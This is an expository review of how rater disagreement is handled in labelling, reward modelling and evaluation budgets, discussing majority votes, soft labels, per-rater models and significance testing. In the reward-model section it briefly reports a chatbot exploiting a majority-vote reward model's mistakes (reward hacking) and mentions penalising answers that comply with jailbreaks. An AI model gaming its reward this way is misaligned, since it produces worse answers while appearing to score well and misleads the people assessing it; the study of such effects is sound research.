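Most labels become training data, so dataset builders have to decide what a model should learn from a comment its raters disagree about. They usually take a majority vote, which discards the minority's ratings before training. Several methods keep those ratings, but they still predict the ratings of unusual raters less accurately than those of typical ones.

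### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that 70% of a rater pool belongs to group A, where everyone finds jokes about religion offensive, and 30% to group B, where nobody does. For each joke, the builder draws raters at random and takes a majority vote.

| Raters per joke | Jokes labelled "offensive" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 21 | 97% |
| Very many | 100% |

A classifier that must answer yes or no learns to call all these jokes offensive, whichever row describes its training data. If it gives a probability instead, that probability rises from 0.70 towards 1 as the builder pays for more ratings, although opinion in the pool hasn't changed. Extra ratings make the vote more reliable, which leaves less of group B's view in the training data.

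The usual test won't reveal this. If the test labels come from the same kind of vote, the classifier will get nearly all of these jokes right, even though 30% of the pool disagrees with every answer.

Real groups are less uniform, but a majority vote can still hide a group's view. In a pool that was 30% Black and 70% White, about 46% of raters would call the "lynching tree" conversation unsafe, so a large panel would usually label it safe, even though most Black raters would call it unsafe. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work by Prabhakaran and colleagues showing that majority votes can under-represent social groups and pass this bias on to models.

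### Keeping the minority's ratings

The simplest alternative is to train on the share of raters who chose each label, known as a soft label. If $\bar{y}$ is the share who said "offensive" and $q$ is the classifier's probability, training minimises

$$-\big[\bar{y}\ln q + (1-\bar{y})\ln(1-q)\big]$$

which is smallest when $q = \bar{y}$. For the jokes in the example, the classifier learns 0.70 however many raters read each one. (Treating every rating as its own training example has the same effect if all comments have equally many ratings.) A moderation team can then choose its own threshold, but the model can't tell the team who objects.

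A model with a separate output for each rater, like the one in Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 experiment, can. It works as follows:

1. Shared layers turn the comment into a list of numbers.
2. Each rater has a small output layer, which turns those numbers into a prediction of that rater's label.
3. During training, each rating adjusts the shared layers and the output layer of the rater who gave it.
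4. To estimate a group's view, the builder averages the outputs for its members.

In the example, the outputs for A's raters would learn to predict "offensive" and those for B's raters "not offensive". The drawbacks are the shortage of data for each layer, mentioned earlier, and the lack of an output for anyone new.

The builder can also give the model information about the rater, such as age or politics, along with the comment. This works for new raters if their profile helps predict how they rate. Zhang and Çöltekin describe one version, Jury Learning, which Gordon and colleagues published in 2022. It predicts individual raters' labels, and the predicted votes of a "jury" decide the outcome. The builder chooses the jury's make-up, so they still have to decide whose view counts, but they have to do it openly. A jury drawn equally from A and B would be tied on the jokes.

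Zhang and Çöltekin also compared some of these methods. The table adds two models and a hate speech dataset to the F1 scores for toxicity given earlier.

| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each rater | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and rater's profile | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and profile, contrastive training | 0.725 | 0.645 |

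Contrastive training, their own addition, moves raters' profiles closer together in the model when the raters agree and further apart when they disagree.

On hate speech, separate outputs without profiles account for 0.19 of the total gain of 0.31, so much of the benefit may again come simply from not combining the labels by vote. The comparison has no soft-label model, which would have tested this more directly. Profiles that identify individual raters are also a bigger problem here than in the toxicity data, because nearly every rater in the test set also appears in the training set.

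### Which raters the models predict well

Lowmanstone and colleagues asked whose ratings such models get right. They trained 15 algorithms from six families, none of which used demographics, on 46 datasets. They held back up to 5% of the ratings for testing and compared the errors for different raters in the same dataset.

The more a rater disagreed with others, the worse the predictions were. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the average squared error by 0.025, measured as a fraction of the rating scale's squared range (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a five-point scale, that adds 0.4 to the error. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

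They conclude that current methods are biased towards people with popular opinions. That is probably part of the explanation, but careless raters would produce the same pattern, since nobody can predict random clicks. Showing raters some items twice would help to separate the two explanations.

The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. But the study compared raters within a dataset and pooled very different algorithms, so it doesn't show that a dataset with 20 ratings per person is as good as one with 500. Separate outputs may still need plenty of data from each rater.

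Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is good advice for applying a policy, but not for learning what different people think, because such guidelines remove the differences the model is supposed to predict.

A model that predicts individuals poorly may still be useful for groups. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three datasets, including D3 and a collection of chatbot safety ratings. They trained four language models, with and without the raters' profiles, and scored the predictions for individuals, groups and all raters of an item together.

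They argue that averaging cancels out individual quirks, as it does random errors in outsiders' estimates, but preserves the improvement from profiles. Suppose 70% of people find a comment offensive, so that a single answer has a variance of 0.21, and profiles reduce the model's typical error in estimating this share from 0.10 to 0.05. The squared error in predicting one rater's answer then falls by only 3%, from 0.220 to 0.213, while the squared error in predicting the average of 81 raters falls by 60%, from 0.0126 to 0.0051.

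The results partly fit this. Adding profiles and an instruction to reason about them cut the trained models' squared error from 0.120 to 0.075 for all raters together and from 0.198 to 0.181 for groups. For individuals, the F1 score fell slightly, from 0.357 to 0.351. Noise can hide an improvement, but it doesn't explain this drop.

Some of the gain for whole populations may also arise just because profiles make the model's answers vary. Without profiles, the model gets the same input for every rater of a comment, so it will tend to predict the same yes or no for all of them, and the average will be close to 0 or 1. Varied answers move the average towards the middle, which can reduce the squared error even if the variation has nothing to do with who the raters are. Giving the model shuffled profiles would be a simple check.

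### Training on labels from the targeted group

A builder can choose whose labels to use rather than model every rater. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post. The posts are 2,520 statements from an older machine-generated dataset and 4,302 versions to which GPT-4o added surrounding comments.

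Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. In most of these cases, outsiders called the post toxic and members didn't. One example is a claim that all Asians love kung fu movies, followed by a friendly reply. For posts about Asians overall, though, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

The 27.5% figure overstates how far the groups' views differ, because three raters are a very small panel. The average alpha in the dataset is about 0.36, and 40% of posts count as toxic. By a rough calculation, two panels of three raters drawn from the same population would disagree on about 23% of posts. But chance doesn't explain why outsiders lean towards "toxic", and the two sets of ratings differ significantly.

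Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the labels to find out whether the source of the labels matters. They tested each model against group members' labels on 669 posts.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Both groups, by majority vote | 74.9% |
| Members of the targeted group | 75.2% |

Training on members' labels raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. For comparison, Perspective API scored 58.6%, slightly worse than one would expect from labeling every post non-toxic.

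Suvarna and colleagues say that members' labels consistently gave better results than the alternatives, but the evidence is weak. The lead over the combined labels is 0.3 points, or two posts out of 669. The lead over outsiders' labels is 2.9 points, about 19 posts, which is more likely to be real but still not much larger than the sampling error. The combined labels came from six raters instead of three, which may have made up for including outsiders.

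This experiment also seems to be the closest anyone has come to training a model on vicarious ratings. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so the outsiders were answering for other people, although the paper doesn't use the term "vicarious". Nobody appears to have published a model trained on the vicarious ratings in VOICED. Dutta and colleagues used VOICED to predict how each party would label comments, but they worked from its personal ratings.

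Outsiders' answers provided 8 of the 10.9 points, so they were a useful substitute for members' labels. The experiment can't show whether the vicarious question helped, because it didn't include a model trained on what outsiders themselves found toxic. The VOICED results suggest such a model might do just as well.

### One reward for a divided public

Reward models learn from comparisons between two answers. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

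$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. If 90% do, it is 2.197.

The reward gap is 0.405 whether every rater is unsure and would choose A six times out of ten, or 60% of raters would always choose A and 40% would always choose B. Which answer a chatbot gives hardly matters in the first case, but in the second, a chatbot that always gives A leaves 40% of its users with an answer they reject every time. Asking users what they want might work better, but training on the reward gap does not encourage the chatbot to ask.

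*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. Its example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

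Comparisons also don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer. Suppose wealthy students value an answer that omits the grant at 1 and one that mentions it at 0.9, while poor students value them at 0 and 10. If 80% of users are wealthy, mentioning the grant has an average value of 2.72 and omitting it 0.8. But 80% of comparisons favour omitting it, so the reward model scores that answer higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

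With more than two answers, the reward model may not even follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, it ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
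|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. If the builder takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first. The same ratings can therefore train a chatbot to give different answers, depending on when the builder combines them.

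Raters also have a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Paid raters would need some coordination to do this, but it is easier to imagine among users who rate a public chatbot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that reward models should predict a range of scores for each answer, not a single number. They tested this on data from raters told to prefer either helpful answers or harmless ones. The model's scores were more spread out where the two instructions conflicted. Penalising answers with widely spread scores made the model much less likely to prefer those that complied with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training).

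### How reward models handle split votes

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in real preference data. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. The most common reason was length, because some people want a full explanation and others a short reply.

They then tested whether reward models give smaller gaps to pairs that split the raters. Given a random split pair and a random agreed pair, a good model should nearly always give the split pair the smaller gap, and guessing would do so half the time. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes did so 46% of the time, and one trained on every rating did so 44% of the time.

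Keeping all the ratings therefore wasn't enough. It made the model less decisive even where raters agreed. On those pairs, the average probability the model gave to its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. A model can give split pairs a smaller gap only if it can predict from the text which pairs will split people, and these models apparently couldn't. Models that predicted a spread of scores did better, at 62% on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2, but that is still not very good.

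Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify one reason why the spread is hard to learn. If each answer has an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues add a rough grade for each answer (poor, normal or good) and prove that this is enough to determine both numbers.

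In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, soft labels were not consistently more accurate than majority votes. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the soft-label model scored 71.7% after training on MultiPref, and the majority-vote model scored 75.9%. After training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, the soft-label model scored higher (79.4% against 77.7%). Adding the grades raised the best scores to 82.1% and 83.8%.

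The difference between soft and majority labels was clearer when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot. With the majority-vote model, the chatbot's answers soon got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). Quality held up better with the soft-label model, perhaps because that model was less confident about disputed answers. But another reward model scored the answers, so this doesn't show that people would have noticed the difference.

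The grades came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek V4, so some of the gain in accuracy may reflect what those models had already learned. Even a correct spread doesn't show whether raters are unsure or divided.

### Training a chatbot on split ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They compared five approaches to handling disagreement and trained seven language models with each, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses. The table shows the maximum number of labels each approach could supply, calculated from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

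| Method | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, and conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since keeping every rating also gives the model up to three times as many labels. The poor result from training only on unanimous items may also be due more to the tiny dataset than to the missing disagreement.

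Averaging is a better comparison because it also leaves one label per item, and it still clearly beat the majority vote. But an average merges the minority's view into a single number, so its success doesn't show that the model learned anything about minorities. With about three raters per item and a five-point scale, there will often be no majority, while an average uses every rater's answer. Less noise in the labels could explain most of the result.

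The method of combining ratings affected toxicity more than the choice of raters. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than models trained on men's, but the difference was 0.035, about half the gap between averaging and majority voting.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives nearly the opposite advice. Its developers found that when they mixed pairs with conflicting preferences, their reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting. They got better results by describing what each preference was about and using the descriptions to avoid conflicts.

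Both findings make sense if conflicting ratings do harm mainly when the model isn't given the information they depend on. If the model is told that one user wants a short answer and another wants a long one, their ratings no longer conflict. Describing the preference in writing works well for length and format, which users can ask for themselves. It helps much less when raters disagree about whether an answer harms someone else, because whoever writes the description then has to choose a side.

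## How many raters a reliable evaluation needs

Developers also use human ratings to test models, and on a limited budget they must choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. A team that can pay for 1,000 ratings can have one person rate each of 1,000 comments, five people rate each of 200, or fifty people rate each of 20. If $N$ is the number of items and $K$ the number of ratings per item, the budget is $N \times K$ ratings. Most teams choose a $K$ of three to five and take a majority vote.

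If model A beats model B in a reliable test, A should win again with new items and new raters. The usual significance tests account for the choice of items but treat the gold labels as fixed, so they overstate how reliable the result is whenever different raters would have given different labels.

### Simulating the same test many times

No public dataset has enough ratings to check this directly, so Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used simulated ones. They adapted a simulator that Wein and colleagues published in 2023. It works as follows:

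1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, covering how much the average rating varies between items and how much raters differ on the same item.
2. Draw $N$ items from this model and $K$ ratings for each. These are the reference ratings.
3. Draw $K$ answers per item for model A from the same distributions. Model A then behaves like a second panel of people from the same population, which is as good as a model can get.
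4. Do the same for model B, but first shift each item's average by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
5. Score both models against the reference ratings and record the difference.
6. Mix A's and B's answers and draw two new models from the mixture, to see what differences arise between equally good models. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as extreme as the one in step 5.
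7. Repeat thousands of times, average the p-values, and look for the smallest budget at which the average is below 0.05.

The researchers know that A is better, so a test that doesn't detect this has too little data. An average p-value of 0.05 is a fairly demanding standard. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, A would come out ahead in about 99% of repeats, and its lead would be significant in about 75%.

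### The case for more than ten ratings per item

Homan and colleagues fitted the simulator to seven datasets, most of them with three to six ratings per item. One of their metrics was mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between a model's mean answer on an item and the raters' mean. On the toxicity data, separating the models by MAE took 500 ratings when $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, 2,000 when it was 0.1 and 10,000 when it was 0.05. Other datasets needed far more, including a set of tweets about Brexit that needed 100,000 ratings at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

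At that $\varepsilon$, 100 ratings per item, the most in the published tables, gave the lowest p-value for six of the seven datasets. Adding ratings stopped helping somewhere before 500 per item.

A made-up example shows why MAE benefits so much from extra ratings. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, answers to the same item have a standard deviation of 0.2, model A is perfect, and model B is off by 0.1 on every item. With one rating per item, chance alone gives A an average error of 0.23. B's average error is 0.24, so it hardly looks worse. With 100 ratings per item, the average error is 0.02 for A and 0.10 for B. The table assumes a budget of 1,000 ratings.

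| Ratings per item | Items | Average gap between A and B | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.030 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.057 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.077 | 7.4 |

The example favours a high $K$ because B makes the same error on every item. Real models do well on some items and badly on others, so ten items would be a poor sample.

The result for 100 ratings per item is also an extrapolation. Five ratings can't show how a hundred people would divide over a comment, so Homan and colleagues had to assume a bell-shaped spread of opinion, and they counted answers beyond either end of the scale as being at that end. If people form two opposed camps on many comments, the best $K$ could be different.

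Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to categorical labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". For every dataset they tested, a budget of at most 1,000 ratings was enough on at least one metric, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always allotted more than ten ratings to each item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that a well-divided budget of around 1,000 ratings can give highly reproducible results.

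The figure of 1,000 is the budget for the most favourable metric on each dataset, not a general rule. A team that uses a different metric may need many times more. The budget also depends on how much the models differ, as the toxicity figures show.

Korn and Welty compare the choice to judging a restaurant. A thousand people can each try one meal, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals. In the second case, one fussy eater affects all 50 scores. The simulations left out this effect because they treated every rating as if it came from a new person.

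### What changes when the simulation tracks raters

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They sampled real ratings with replacement from existing datasets, a technique called bootstrapping, and made model B worse by randomly changing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its answers.

DICES-350, the chatbot safety data, suits this well because every rater judged every conversation. In the tracked version, the researchers drew a set of conversations and a set of raters, and used each rater's own answers for all the conversations, so a strict rater was strict throughout. In the untracked version, they drew a new set of raters for each conversation.

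With 5,000 ratings and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 in the simulation that tracked raters and 0.019 in the one that didn't. Both are below 0.05, but the gap is about what 50% more independent ratings would produce. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the simulation without tracking needed 25,000 ratings for a significant difference in accuracy, while with tracking the difference wasn't significant even at 50,000.

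The untracked version makes a test look stronger than it is because one person's labels aren't independent of one another, the same problem that standard significance tests have. The simplest case is an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people call unsafe. If $R$ different raters divide the work equally, the variance of that average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

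where the three variances on top describe differences between items, differences in strictness between raters, and everything else. An analysis that ignores repeated raters in effect replaces $R$ with $NK$.

Suppose 40 people each rate the same 125 conversations, for 5,000 ratings in total, and the variance is 0.05 between conversations, 0.02 between raters and 0.15 for the residual. The standard error is then 3.0 percentage points. If 5,000 different people had each given one of those ratings, it would be 2.1 points. Having the same 40 people rate more conversations wouldn't reduce the error that comes from differences between raters.

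In the toxicity data, five people rated each batch of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues drew whole batches with their raters, the budget needed for accuracy at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, with one rating per comment in both cases. If 500 comments come in 25 batches and one person rates each batch, only 25 people supply the labels. By the survey correction described earlier, a correlation of 0.2 among one person's labels would be enough to make the required budget almost five times as large.

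But part of the increase may come from the resampling. Drawing 20 comments with replacement from a batch of 20 gives only about 13 different ones on average, so the simulated tests contain many duplicates. The researchers also tried only certain budgets (500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on), so "five times" is approximate.

Datasets often leave out the anonymous rater IDs that this analysis requires, and without them nobody can tell whether 5,000 ratings came from 40 people or 4,000.

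### The best number of ratings depends on the metric

Accuracy and F1 compare a model's most common answer with the raters' most common label. In this study, MAE and the Jensen-Shannon distance compare the whole distribution of labels, so a 55 to 45 split counts as different from a 95 to 5 split. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

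| Metric | DICES-350, untracked | DICES-350, tracked | Toxicity, untracked | Toxicity, by batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25,000 (20) | Over 50,000 | 1,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) |
| F1 | 5,000 (1) | 50,000 (100) | 1,000 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| MAE | 1,000 (80) | 2,500 (100) | 1,000 (8) | 2,500 (10) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 2,500 (80) | 2,500 (100) | 500 (20) | 2,500 (10) |

On the toxicity data, one rating per comment is best for the two majority-vote metrics, while the other two need 8 to 20. On DICES-350, the metrics that compare distributions need 80 to 100 ratings per conversation, but they reach significance with a much smaller total number of ratings.

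Finding the majority label takes few ratings when most people agree. If 90% of people would call a comment harmless, a single rater gives the majority label 90% of the time. If only 60% would, a single rater gives it 60% of the time, the majority vote of a panel of five 68% of the time, and that of a panel of 41 about 90% of the time. A dataset with many items on which people are closely divided can therefore need many ratings per item even to get the majority labels right.

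The preference for one rating may also be partly an artefact of the toxicity data, which has only five raters per comment, so drawing 40 or 100 ratings repeats the same five opinions. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the raters in DICES-350, its p-values followed much the same pattern as those for the toxicity data.

Homan and colleagues make a similar distinction between MAE and "wins", the share of items on which one model is closer to the raters than the other. They say that wins benefits more from additional items, because a small change in a model's score on an item usually doesn't change which model is closer. The argument is sensible, but their tables only partly support it. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the best $K$ for wins was also 100 on six of the seven datasets. The best $K$ was lower for wins than for MAE mainly at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2.

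A team should choose a metric that fits how the system will be used, not one that simply needs fewer ratings to reach significance. If a moderation system will remove comments based on the majority label, the team needs to know how often the system gets that label right, even if mean absolute error (MAE) would distinguish two candidate systems with a tenth of the ratings.

### Why a translation study favoured one rating

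Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) give the opposite advice in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They recommend collecting one rating per item and spending the rest of the budget on more items. In their study, professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 English documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three translators rated each document, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by using only some of the ratings.

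Stability here is the probability that a repeat study agrees with the direction of every significant difference in the first study. If the first study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C than D, the repeat has to put A above B and C above D. For the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

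The advice probably differs mainly because the scores differ. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score, so the variance formula above applies. If the budget $NK$ and the number of raters stay fixed, a higher $K$ increases the first term, because there are fewer items, and leaves the last two unchanged. A second rating of the same item therefore doesn't improve an average, but it does improve MAE. MAE takes the size of the error on each item before averaging, so random errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

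In the Chinese data, such errors largely cancelled in the average. Two translators' rankings of the systems had a correlation of only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents they shared (measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings).

Riley and colleagues also had the same person rate every system's translation of a document, so a harsh rater was harsh on every system. For German, this made the rankings about twice as stable as assigning translations to raters without such a rule. They also weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. That makes sense for translation errors, but for ratings of offensiveness it would erase real differences in how much people tolerate.

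They compared only one rating with two, all from trained professionals, and they warn that other tasks may differ. They also cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, in which scoring individual translations well required at least 15 ratings from non-experts. The case for more ratings per item in *Forest vs Tree* isn't settled either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt showing that labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones, given a large enough budget and certain assumptions about comparing two models.

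A company that wants to know which of two chatbots gives more unsafe replies on average faces much the same problem as the translation researchers. It should test many conversations, use many different raters, and have the same people rate both chatbots. If it wants to know whether a model can predict how the public divides over each conversation, it needs many ratings per conversation.

### How many raters from each group

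In their 2024 paper on vicarious ratings, Pandita and colleagues left open how many raters each group needs on each item for the labels to represent the target audience fairly. The question remains even if a project recruits mostly Independents to save money.

The budget studies show that three to five ratings are often too few for comparing distributions, and that the number of different raters matters as well as the number of ratings. They don't establish how many raters are needed from each demographic group. Homan and colleagues ignored who the raters were, and the 2026 study that tracks raters leaves demographic groups to future work.

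By standard sample-size calculations, a project needs roughly 96 members of a group to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, what share of the group finds a particular comment offensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap between two groups on one comment, it needs about 94 raters from each. Black and White raters differed by 34 points on the "lynching tree" conversation. Detecting a gap that large with the same reliability would take about 30 raters from each group, and DICES-350 has 23 Black and 25 White raters. With six raters per party, the minimum in VOICED, only a gap of around 80 points or more would usually be statistically significant on a single comment.

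A project needs fewer ratings per item if its only goal is to estimate a group's average over many items. One rater from the group per item can be enough, provided that many different members take part. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* takes this approach of estimating averages, with the average rating in each group as its basic target. If members' personal rates of calling conversations unsafe have a standard deviation of 14 points, the average of nine people is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, however many conversations they read. With 100 people, the uncertainty is about 3 points.

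*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) comes closest to a direct answer. It measures polarization, meaning how far the ratings of a comment form separate peaks, and tests whether groups such as men and women explain it. It finds that this test typically needs no more than 20 raters per comment. Five are too few because the measure needs at least three people in each group, and splitting five raters between two groups leaves one group with two at most. Reliability also stops improving at some point, even with more comments and ratings.

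But 20 is the total for a comment, and a group that makes up 10% of the pool would supply only two of them on average. With random assignment, some comments get no raters from the group. Ivey and colleagues attribute their method's lower accuracy for the simulated minority mainly to having too few ratings from that group. If a minority makes up 20% of the pool and each item gets five ratings, about a third of the items would have no minority rater.

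Recruiting a fixed number of raters from each group, as VOICED did, is much more efficient than assigning raters at random. To have a 95% chance of getting at least three raters from a group that makes up 10% of the pool, a project would have to assign 61 random raters to a comment.
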